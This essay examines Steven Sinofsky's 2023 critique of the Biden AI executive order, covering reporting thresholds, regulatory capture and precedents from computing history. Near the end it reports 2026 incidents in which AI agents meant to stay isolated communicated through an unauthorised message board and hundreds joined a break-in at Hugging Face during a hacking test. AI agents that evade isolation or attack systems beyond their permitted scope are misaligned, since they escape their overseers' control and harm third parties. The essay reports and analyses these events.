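# Steven Sinofsky's Critique of the Biden Executive Order on AI as Premature Regulation

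## What did the order require, and who was Steven Sinofsky?

Steven Sinofsky, who had led Office and then Windows at Microsoft, published *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* on 1 November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI). He called the order a "premature and pessimistic political solution to unknown technical problems". He saw it as a plain example of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He also objected that Biden had gone around Congress.

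An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It must rest on powers that the Constitution or existing law already gives, and a later president can withdraw it, as Donald Trump withdrew Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Biden issued the order, number 14110, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was unusually long, at an estimated 20,000 words (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Very few of them put a duty on anyone outside the government.

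### Instructions to agencies

The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 2 sets out eight principles, from safety and competition to privacy and leadership abroad, and sections 4 to 11 cover them in turn. Most of the text in those later sections gives federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI-related cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how much AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the Attorney General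 had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing.

Section 4.6 required a study of open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter, but did not restrict them. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on the models' risks and benefits and send the president a report with recommendations.

None of this bound companies, but some of it could have led to rules that did. Section 4.3 required officials to turn security guidelines for critical infrastructure into mandatory rules, by regulation or other means, within 240 days of the guidelines' completion. Section 4.4 required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Sinofsky suspected that the order's mild phrases would serve as "springboards for further regulations", and these two sections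 support his suspicion.

Biden also could not instruct independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. The order's definition of "agency" leaves them out, so the text only "encourages" them to consider using the powers they have.

Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. It gave the White House budget office 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices included checking the quality of the data, telling people that AI was in use, and letting them appeal a bad decision to a human. Companies selling AI to the government would have to meet these rules under their contracts. The section also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI and told them to give staff secure access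 to it, at least for experiments and low-risk routine work. These last provisions fit poorly with Sinofsky's view that the order's purpose was to "throttle" the technology.

Section 5 was even more favorable to AI development. It started a pilot of a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers, ordered at least four new AI research institutes in addition to the existing 25, and set a goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025. To bring in foreign specialists, Section 5.1 gave the State Department and Homeland Security 90 days to speed up visas for people coming to work, study or do research in AI. It also told Homeland Security to review the immigration routes for people of extraordinary ability and startup founders, and to continue overhauling the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. Several provisions required officials only to "consider" a new rule.

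Sinofsky called the section's aim "awesome" but disliked its method. He wrote that the country needed general immigration reform, and that a special exception for AI would lead companies to word their job advertisements to fit it, which large firms could do more easily than new ones. He discussed the visas but not the research programmes.

The order also created a White House AI Council to coordinate this work. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its members were the holders of 28 named offices and anyone else in government the chair invited.

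Sinofsky emphasized the breadth of the order's basic definition of AI, which came from a 2020 law that funded AI research. The law defined AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Sinofsky pointed out that a stock-picking spreadsheet on a 1981 personal computer would qualify. He was right that the definition was broad, but it mostly governed what agencies had to study and how they had to manage their own systems. The duties on companies depended on a much narrower definition.

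### What companies had to report

Those duties are in section 4.2, and Biden based them on the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to The New Atlantis' *A President’s Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Congress designed the Act to help private industry supply what the country needs in a national security crisis, and using it to regulate an emerging technology "surely strains the law's intent". Biden tries to meet that objection in the section's first line, which directs the Secretary of Commerce to act "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. On this reading, AI is a kind of defence supply, and the reports are a way to check that the supply is sound. The order told the Secretary to require the reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, rather than commanding companies directly.

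The first group that had to report was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and uses across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

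Developers of these models had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers, physical or digital;
- who owned and held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had done in red-team tests under NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer.

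Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

The second group was any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, a set of machines linked so they can work on one job. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

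The order set computing thresholds above which a model or computer cluster had to be reported. They were measured in operations, which are single basic arithmetic steps by a computer. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if it sat in a single data centre, had networking of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines, and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second.

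The model and cluster figures fit together. Take a cluster exactly at its threshold and suppose it runs at its theoretical maximum without a pause. It reaches the model threshold after

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. No real cluster keeps up its theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold would fall in 1,000 seconds at full speed, less than 17 minutes. A cluster a tenth as large would have escaped the reporting duty for clusters, but after 116 days at full speed its owner would have had a reportable model all the same.

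The figures in the order were provisional and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis". Sinofsky quoted the figures and attacked them as hard-coded limits of the kind every programmer learns to regret, but he left out the sentence that made them temporary.

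"Limit" is a misleading word here. Ben Thompson made a similar mistake in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published in Stratechery, his widely read newsletter on the technology business, when he wrote that a company could exceed the limits if it was "registered and approved". Section 4.2 doesn't provide for approval. A company could train a model of any size and release it when it liked, as long as it reported. Whether even the reporting requirement favoured the largest developers is a separate and fair question.

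For cloud computing companies, Biden invoked a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. He relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that had been in force since 2015. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could aid cyberattacks. The providers would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The interim test combined the two general thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the reportable size. The proposed rules would bind nobody until the department made them final.

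So only the reporting requirement in section 4.2(a) was due to impose new duties on private companies within months, and it applied to the few firms that could afford computing on this scale.

### Sinofsky's career and interests

Sinofsky had spent most of his career at Microsoft, one of the companies that such rules were likely to affect. He joined in 1989 as an engineer on programming tools and later oversaw six major releases of Office, according to the speaker biography on SaaStr's *Steven Sinofsky*. By 2003 Microsoft listed him in its annual report as senior vice president for Office. He then moved to Windows, where he ran the engineering of Windows 7. Microsoft (2009) announced his promotion that July to president of the Windows division, in charge of both engineering and marketing. Microsoft (2012) announced his departure, effective immediately, on 12 November of that year, soon after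 the launch of Windows 8.

Those 23 years included the federal antitrust case against Microsoft. In the essay, Sinofsky presented himself as a technologist, a student of innovation, and an executive who had "long experienced the impact of regulation on innovation". His experience shows in his discussion of software, where he is most specific, including about what engineers could and could not fix in 1990. He is much less specific about the law.

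He had also joined Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, as a board partner in August 2013. CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2013) quoted him as saying he would represent the firm on the boards of companies it had invested in, without being a full-time member of the firm. He held the same title in April 2026, when the firm posted a16z's *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven Sinofsky About Apple* (2026).

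A venture firm makes money when young companies grow, so a rule that burdens young AI companies more than incumbents (companies already established in a market) is bad for its business. Sinofsky's central complaint was that the order would do this. But his past ties were to Microsoft, which was among the incumbents he accused because it was OpenAI's partner. CRN reported that Microsoft had awarded him shares worth some $14.2 million under his retirement agreement. These connections don't settle whether he was right. He closed the essay with a note that all opinions in it were his own.

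The essay appeared as number 211 of his newsletter, *Hardcore Software*. Sinofsky had already written about the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm justifies action before there is proof of it, in *205. Regulating AI* (15 May 2023). In the opening, the only part readable without an email sign-up, he observed that people had been writing for decades about the risks of computers more intelligent than humans, and asked whether the alarm of 2023 reflected a new risk or "simply a desire to finally declare those worries real". He granted that nobody wants to dismiss real risks. His tone had hardened by November, when he was responding to the order.

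The date of the November essay, 1 November, comes from a footnote in Hon (2023), *s16e19*, a newsletter issue of Friday 3 November. The footnote beside it dates Thompson's article two months too early, but the essay's date can be off by only a few days. Sinofsky wrote that Biden had released the order "this week", and the signing was on Monday 30 October. By that Friday, Dan Hon had already read the essay and disagreed with it.

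## Was it too early to regulate AI, and does the history of computing show it?

Sinofsky's main objection to the order was that it came too soon. He never set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Rules work when they answer problems that people already know from experience.
2. AI in late 2023 had no such problems, because it had no products on the market.
3. Existing law already covers people who do harm with AI.
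4. So new rules for AI would stop useful inventions and solve nothing.

Sinofsky drew on his years at Microsoft for the first premise. In 2002 the company began Trustworthy Computing, a campaign to make its products secure. The PC was about 20 years old, and the engineers were dealing with "known behaviors and problems". He thought the AI of 2023 was about as mature as the PC of 1990, which had two megabytes of memory and no networking. He argued that a 1990 rule requiring all software to accept security updates would have failed because companies lacked the connections and testing tools to send updates reliably. He likened a demand that AI always give true answers to a demand that software makers in 1990 certify their programs "bug free", which anyone in the field would have laughed at.

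For the third premise, he pointed to the professions. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape liability by blaming the computer, and discrimination is illegal whatever tool a lender or employer uses. He thought singling out AI would do harm because insurers would raise their rates for professionals who used it and plaintiffs' lawyers would look for cases.

The bug-free comparison is right about engineering, but the order did not require models to be right all the time. Section 4 required developers of the largest models to report how they had tested them, and a software company could have met a similar requirement in 1990. Such reports are also one way for regulators to get the experience that Sinofsky said they lacked.

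His second premise is the weakest. He wrote that there were "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems", one paragraph after describing "AI products just in market less than a year". In *Managing ‘A.I.’ Risks*, on his technology blog Pixel Envy, Nick Heer replied that companies such as OpenAI were already selling access to models with sexual and cultural biases. Sinofsky also discussed driverless cars in San Francisco, and said there was "absolutely no doubt" that such cars were safer than human drivers. Eight days before he published, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the permits of one operator, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street. The department acted under rules written specifically for driverless cars, which also counts against the third premise.

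Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that waiting do little harm. Microsoft's own history shows that waiting can be harmful. Sinofsky recalled that engineers had seen the PC's first security problems decades before Trustworthy Computing. The company acted after worms such as Code Red had spread through hundreds of thousands of computers in 2001. The delay hurt its customers. They could repair most of the damage, but nobody could repair the damage from a biological weapon, one of the dangers the order listed. Sinofsky granted that the listed dangers were "quite worrisome and legitimate concerns", but he argued that the internet and weaker AI models already gave people the same help. That claim was about the models of 2023, and it could stop being true as models improved.

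### Imagined limits and real ones

Sinofsky asked readers to imagine what would have been lost if governments had regulated earlier technologies when they were new. In one example, someone in the 1970s worries that electronic calculators will do arithmetic faster than the best humans, so the government limits the speed of microprocessors or the size of the numbers they can handle. In another, someone fears an all-knowing communications network, so the government limits how many computers may connect to it. In his most elaborate example, only IBM may build large databases, and everyone else must keep theirs small or follow rules that IBM helped to write.

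Sinofsky insisted that such limits "are not fantasies" because many people would have liked them. But his evidence was books, films and university debates, and he cited no bill or draft regulation. He summarized the period this way: "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have." The US government regulated computing repeatedly in those decades, so it is possible to check whether those regulations restrained invention, sale or use.

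Encryption is his best case. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could sell it freely at home, but the versions they exported generally had to use 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys that Americans could use had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France used borrowed computers to break a 40-bit session of the Netscape browser in eight days. The controls held back US software companies in foreign markets until the government relaxed them in 1999, according to *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars* on Pessimists Archive, a site that collects past panics about technology. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, adds that by about 2000 the Clinton administration had also dropped its push to control encryption inside the country. The export rule left a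 lasting weakness, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys.

These controls mainly restricted sales abroad, but they also affected research, because academics risked prosecution for publishing code online. Sinofsky was wrong to say that the government had "temporarily" banned encryption, because Americans could always use it within the United States. It is also doubtful that the rule was premature. Officials were already familiar with the problem of foreign governments hiding their messages, and they applied a Cold War rule to a new consumer market. The encryption controls therefore illustrate the problem of badly designed rules more than that of regulating too early.

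The government also limited computers by their speed, much as in Sinofsky's imagined example, but only for export. Under a defence law that Congress passed in 1997, companies had to notify officials before they sold a computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. American engineers kept designing faster chips throughout, and ordinary machines soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a machine the government considered a weapon. By early 2002 the limit was 95 times higher, at 190,000 million operations per second. This history counts against Sinofsky's picture of a government that left computing alone, but it supports his complaint that fixed technical numbers go out of date.

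Databases are his weakest example, because Congress legislated on computerised records in the decade he held up as a model. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to learn what credit bureaus held on them and to dispute errors, and limited who could buy the reports. The Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to publish a notice of each system of personal records they kept, and barred most disclosures without consent. Congress wrote in the Act that computers had "greatly magnified the harm to individual privacy". Both laws restricted how databases could be used without limiting their size or who could build them, and the database industry grew enormously afterwards.

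Contrary to Sinofsky's IBM story, antitrust cases against AT&T and IBM probably helped invention elsewhere, even as they restrained what the two companies could sell and how. A 1956 settlement kept AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, out of the computer business and made it license its existing patents, largely for free. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, and that June IBM announced that it would charge separately for software it had bundled with its machines. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision, but independent companies could now compete to sell programs, including databases.

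One law did regulate design. Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* lists the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act among the measures Congress passed in the 1990s. The 1994 Act required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could listen in. It exempted internet services at first.

Sinofsky was right that the federal government never capped what computers could do within the United States, but he was wrong to infer that it had waited for computing to mature before acting. The order's reporting requirements for private companies also look more like the notices required for computer exports than a limit on chip speed.

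### Was AI moving more slowly than the microprocessor?

Biden justified acting at once by citing the "rapid speed" of AI's progress. Sinofsky answered that however fast AI was advancing, it was not matching the exponential growth of microprocessors, data storage or the early web.

Moore's law, the usual measure for microprocessors, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 41 per cent a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, which means that it doubled about every five or six months. Over ten years the two rates give

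2^5 = 32 times as many transistors, and

4^10 ≈ 1,000,000 times as much training computation, even at the lower estimate.

On this measure Sinofsky had it backwards, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Moore's law describes chips getting cheaper for the same work, while training runs grew partly because companies bought many more chips and ran them for longer. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for decades. Computation is also only an input, so a thousand times more of it doesn't necessarily make a model a thousand times more capable.

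Sinofsky had anticipated this last point when he wrote that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's capabilities, let alone of their "velocity, direction, or acceleration". The objection was reasonable in 2023, when a model could score well on an exam and still fail at the job the exam was for. But without such a measure, Sinofsky also had no basis for claiming that AI was advancing more slowly than the microprocessor. Transistor counts are also a poor guide to how useful a computer is.

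### Acting early and waiting

Several of Sinofsky's critics accepted that rules slow invention but denied that this settles whether to regulate AI. In a reply that Heer quoted in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I.*, the technology journalist Ian Betteridge pointed out that nobody gets a permit to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that chemistry experiments in a garage can break the law. He considered such limits entirely justified and thought that AI companies, given their talk of changing the world, should "get used to a little stifling too".

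Sinofsky could answer that people knew what radiation and explosives do before they regulated them. He used nuclear power himself as an example of government getting in the way, and blamed the government's choices for the country having plenty of warheads and few power stations. Biology offers a harder case for him. Scientists had learned to move genes between organisms, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that banned some of these experiments in the laboratories it funded. Nobody had been hurt and there was no product to sell. The agency loosened the guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety came in, and in 1982 regulators approved the first drug made this way, human insulin. The government had restrained invention itself because it feared harm, and an industry still grew. The guidelines may have done so little damage because they were easy to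 loosen.

Betteridge's comparison has support from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said in October 2026 that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines (Revell, 2026). Smith called for global regulation, including an emergency brake for developers and incident reporting. Milk is a weak example for his case, because governments regulated it after it had made people ill for generations, which is consistent with Sinofsky's first premise. Sinofsky would also expect one of the largest AI companies to call for rules, because it is an incumbent.

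Heer's reply went further than Betteridge's. He agreed that early rules hamper a young industry, but he thought waiting was worse because by the time the problems are clear, the companies are large enough to write the laws themselves. He also wrote that calling AI a young industry was "a little bit of a smokescreen" when some of the world's most valuable companies were building it. He expected careful, easily adjusted rules to help the industry in the end by making its products more trusted. But he shared Sinofsky's dislike of regulating AI by executive order.

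Online privacy is the best evidence for Heer's view. The US still had no general privacy law in 2023, decades after the web appeared, and Sinofsky himself wrote that such laws were "most needed" now. Signal's *NDSS keynote*, a speech from the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, presents this as the other half of the encryption story. It says that trusting industry and the free market while treating the government as the only threat to people's rights was a strategic mistake of the 1990s. In the late 1990s Congress passed laws on particular kinds of personal data, including medical records, financial records and information that websites collect from young children. It left most other online data to the companies that gathered it, and those companies now have a great deal to lose from any new rule. Heer's claim that early rules are the lesser evil is still a judgement, and he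 did not estimate what they would have cost.

Winter and Bullock took a middle position in 2026, proposing that governments avoid heavy rules for now while building up their capacity to act. They accept Sinofsky's view that officials know too little, and treat it as a reason for officials to learn more. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) sides with Sinofsky.

Sinofsky distrusted the government's capacity to regulate AI. He argued that no agency would want to face a disaster after going easy on a new technology, so it was a "safe bet" that officials would answer the order's deadlines with recommendations to curtail AI. But in at least one important report, published in July 2024, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to respond if the risks grew.

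### The security incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026 there were many AI products and many problems. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it was investigating three real-world incidents in its own security tests, according to Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*.

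In October, attackers began exploiting newly found flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, attributed the break-ins to the hacking ability of the leading models. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (2026), he called those days "probably the worst the world has ever seen" for computer security.

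Sinofsky still held his position on 27 July, when a16z posted an interview with him titled *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*. According to a16z's summary, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of its risks. These were the first and third premises of his 2023 argument. The summary omits the claim that AI has no products on the market, which by then would have been impossible to defend.

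Sinofsky published an essay on security, *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, on 30 August. According to his one-line summary, AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but "not the fundamental nature of the problem". According to a16z's description of another interview, he argued that the language people use for AI failures makes them harder to understand. People were debating such language at the time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents on the message board as several AI "civilizations", and critics objected that such talk drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts the critics' point about responsibility but defends the human terms as a way to make the danger clear to people outside the field.

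The best support for Sinofsky's thesis comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026), the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

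His thesis fits the break-in at Hugging Face less well. Programs have gotten out of their makers' control before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread much further than he had planned, and a court convicted him under a two-year-old computer crime law. But prosecutors could show that Morris meant to break into other people's computers. In July 2026 the agents attacked a real company during a test, and it is much harder to name a person who intended that. Security specialists asked early on whether anyone could be held accountable.

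The summer's events also weaken the claim that the order dealt with unknown problems. The order's 2023 definition of a dangerous model already included automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws and the evasion of human control, and Sinofsky quoted both phrases in his essay that year. In his account of the PC, twelve years passed between 1990 and Trustworthy Computing in 2002. On that timetable, AI's equivalent would have been due in about 2035, twelve years after the order, but the problems arrived in less than three. This doesn't prove that reports to the Commerce Department would have prevented them.

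Even if Sinofsky is right that only speed and scale have changed, that change may justify new rules. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that society's systems are "designed for more human paces of cognition". He pointed to the large number of software flaws that AI models were already finding, and expected them to find similarly large numbers in other systems of rules. A company that takes a month to repair a flaw is reasonably safe if attackers need two months to find it, but is in serious trouble if they need an hour. Congress reasoned similarly when it passed the Privacy Act in 1974. The government had long kept files on citizens, but computers now allowed it to search and share them on a scale that had not been possible when earlier laws were written.

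## Did the order's computing thresholds favour large companies?

Sinofsky wrote that fixed numbers in a rule, such as the order's computing thresholds, go out of date and that engineers work around them in the meantime. He also believed that the largest AI companies had supplied the numbers and would gain from them, because only large companies could deal with all the officials involved.

### Fixed numbers in a rule

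Sinofsky imagined a regulator of early spreadsheets to show how a fixed number becomes outdated. The regulator sees that the largest spreadsheets have 255 rows, concludes that people could not follow anything larger, and treats 255 as a hard limit. But the software stops there only because it counts rows with 8-bit numbers, and five years later computers have advanced.

Sinofsky wrongly linked the 8-bit numbers to Intel's 8086, a 16-bit chip that could handle numbers up to 65,535, but his example still works. The largest number eight bits can hold is 2^8 − 1 = 255, and VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, appeared on an 8-bit machine in 1979 with a limit of 254 rows. Lotus 1-2-3 allowed 2,048 rows in 1983, and Excel has allowed 1,048,576 since 2007. A law that froze the 1979 limit would have been a nuisance within four years. Sinofsky also cited the old limits on encryption keys, and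 said that such constraints only "force innovation in another direction".

An outdated reporting threshold does less damage than an outdated maximum. A developer that passed 10^26 operations had to tell the government but could keep training, whereas nobody could add row 256 under the spreadsheet law. Ben Thompson and other critics wrote as if the order's numbers were a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* described them as thresholds for how much computing power developers could use. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected that month to "size/compute caps" on models, in a remark that Willison (2023) posted on his programming blog. Chollet compared them to caps on the size of databases, as Sinofsky had, and predicted that they would not age well. An outdated reporting threshold gives the government too many reports or too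 few, and too few is worse because officials might not hear about a dangerous model.

Biden had also told the Secretary of Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date. In a proposed rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. Sinofsky could fairly point out that the bureau proposed changing the networking figure less than a year after the order. The bureau also clarified how to count operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the bureau counted as two operations. Without that clarification, two companies could have reported figures for the same training run that differed by a factor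 of two.

The power to change the thresholds could also have brought more companies under the rules. The law firm Covington advised in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, but that agencies could expand them at their discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and defended the order, thought the threshold might eventually have to come down because better training methods get more capability out of the same computation, making new models trained with 10^26 operations more dangerous each year.

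Operations are a poor measure of risk, and the main reason to count them anyway is that a developer can work out from its chips and schedule how much computation a training run will use, but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the 10^26 threshold on these grounds, and adds that only a few companies can train at this scale, once or twice a year. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), Hammond told a House subcommittee that dangerous abilities "do not necessarily correlate" with computation. He still considered it a reliable proxy for the performance of general-purpose models, and liked that it left nearly all AI research unaffected.

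### Who chose the numbers?

Sinofsky admitted that he had "no idea" where the thresholds came from, but offered "a good guess" that they came from the people testifying before Congress. By the end of the same paragraph, he stated without qualification that someone had proposed them precisely because they would not affect where the leading companies were already heading.

The available evidence on whether the order's drafters meant to favour large companies is mixed. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes his belief that Big Tech had become arrogant and that Washington had protected it, so he was unlikely to give the largest companies an advantage on purpose. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* attributes much of the drafting to a research organisation rather than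 a company. But RAND was receiving large grants for AI work from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had earlier given money to OpenAI. The leading developers had also helped to spread the general idea of using computation to decide which models to regulate. In July 2023 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write a paper on regulating the most advanced models, which discussed training computation as one way to define them.

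None of this shows that a company picked the 10^26 threshold. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), industry and Republicans saw the mandatory disclosures as an overreach at the time, which would be surprising if industry had designed them. But "industry" includes start-ups and investors as well as OpenAI, so this reaction doesn't rule out Sinofsky's guess.

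The size of the number is better evidence than its authorship. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was therefore

10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 4.8 times higher.

Hammond had told Congress that it was about a hundred times higher. The smaller figure matters because the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate the leading developers would reach the threshold in about a year, and everyone else later or never. If the incumbents wrote the rule, they would be the first who had to obey it. Sinofsky could reply that they didn't mind, since they could easily afford the paperwork and would have years of practice by the time a challenger had to do it.

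Sinofsky also cited the order's list of officials as evidence. The White House AI Council had 29 named members, counting the chair, and he wrote that only the largest companies would be able to cope with "29 different executive departments". But the council's role was to coordinate agencies. It had no power to approve a model, and developers had to report only to the Commerce Department. Its duties, as listed in the Federal Register, did include "industry engagement", and OpenAI would get a meeting more easily than a company with ten employees would.

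Sinofsky had a stronger argument about selling software to hospitals or the government. He named three sets of requirements, for data security, federal systems and medical records, and said that few new companies manage to meet them. If agencies had followed the order by writing AI rules for health care, transport and lending, small companies would have had to meet those too, even if their models fell below the computing thresholds.

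### The backlash of late 2023

Thompson's article in Stratechery did much to spread the capture argument. He quoted Sinofsky's essay at length and fully endorsed its conclusion. He also counted the signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, seven from Microsoft, two junior employees from Meta, and none from Apple or Amazon. Thompson concluded that "the early AI winners seem the most invested in generating alarm", and that rules based on the alarm would hurt their competitors.

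Thompson himself called this analysis "ultra-cynical", and the count of signers is weak evidence for it. Google had by far the most, although he ranked OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of it. He explained that Google was slow to release products and so benefited from caution. On this reasoning, a company's signatures suggest self-interest whether it is ahead or behind. The timing also weakens his argument. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and had no commercial lead to protect for years afterwards. People who worried about AI founded some of these companies, so it isn't surprising that their employees signed. Altman could still have both believed in the danger and welcomed rules that suited his company.

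Others made the same accusation that autumn. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research group, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected scientists, answered that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

Two weeks before the order, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that argued slowing AI would cost lives and listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. Sinofsky opened his essay with a link to an open letter to Biden, in which investors and developers, including Andreessen, objected to the order's possible effects on open-source AI. Thompson's advice to examine the motives of any "self-interested actor" also applies to the order's critics. That December, a16z led an investment in Mistral, a French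 developer of open models.

Not all groups that spoke for small companies agreed with Andreessen. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, called the order a "mixed bag" in *What's in the AI executive order*, with much depending on what the agencies did next.

Sinofsky disliked the order, as the accelerationists did, but he was less certain about AI. They wanted to build it as fast as possible because they expected it to transform everything. He was "by no means certain" that it would be the next great technology platform, and thought it might just become part of existing products. He also accepted that the people he called alarmists might have a case, and told them to take it to Congress. His essay therefore opposes this order at this time but leaves room for a law.

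### What reporting would have cost

Sinofsky ended his essay by recommending Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order*, a detailed summary by one of the order's defenders. Mowshowitz found that the order mostly demanded reports, "almost entirely from within the government". He thought its angriest critics were treating mild reporting duties for a few giant companies as if they would inevitably lead to the end of free computing. He agreed with them that rules tend to grow and that this was the right reason to be nervous. But he also hoped the order would lead to real restrictions on the most capable models, so some of its supporters shared Sinofsky's suspicion that it was a first step.

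The sharpest disagreement was over open models. Sinofsky wrote that the order was meant to force their advocates into court, and that incumbents wanted this. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, three academics who favour openness, argued in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order was on balance good for openness, at least on paper. They noted that it contained no licensing and no liability for developers, and that every open model so far was well below the threshold. It also asked agencies to promote competition in AI and to watch for dominant firms that might shut others out. Open models stayed below the threshold for as long as the order lasted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest open model of 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, or 38 per cent of the threshold.

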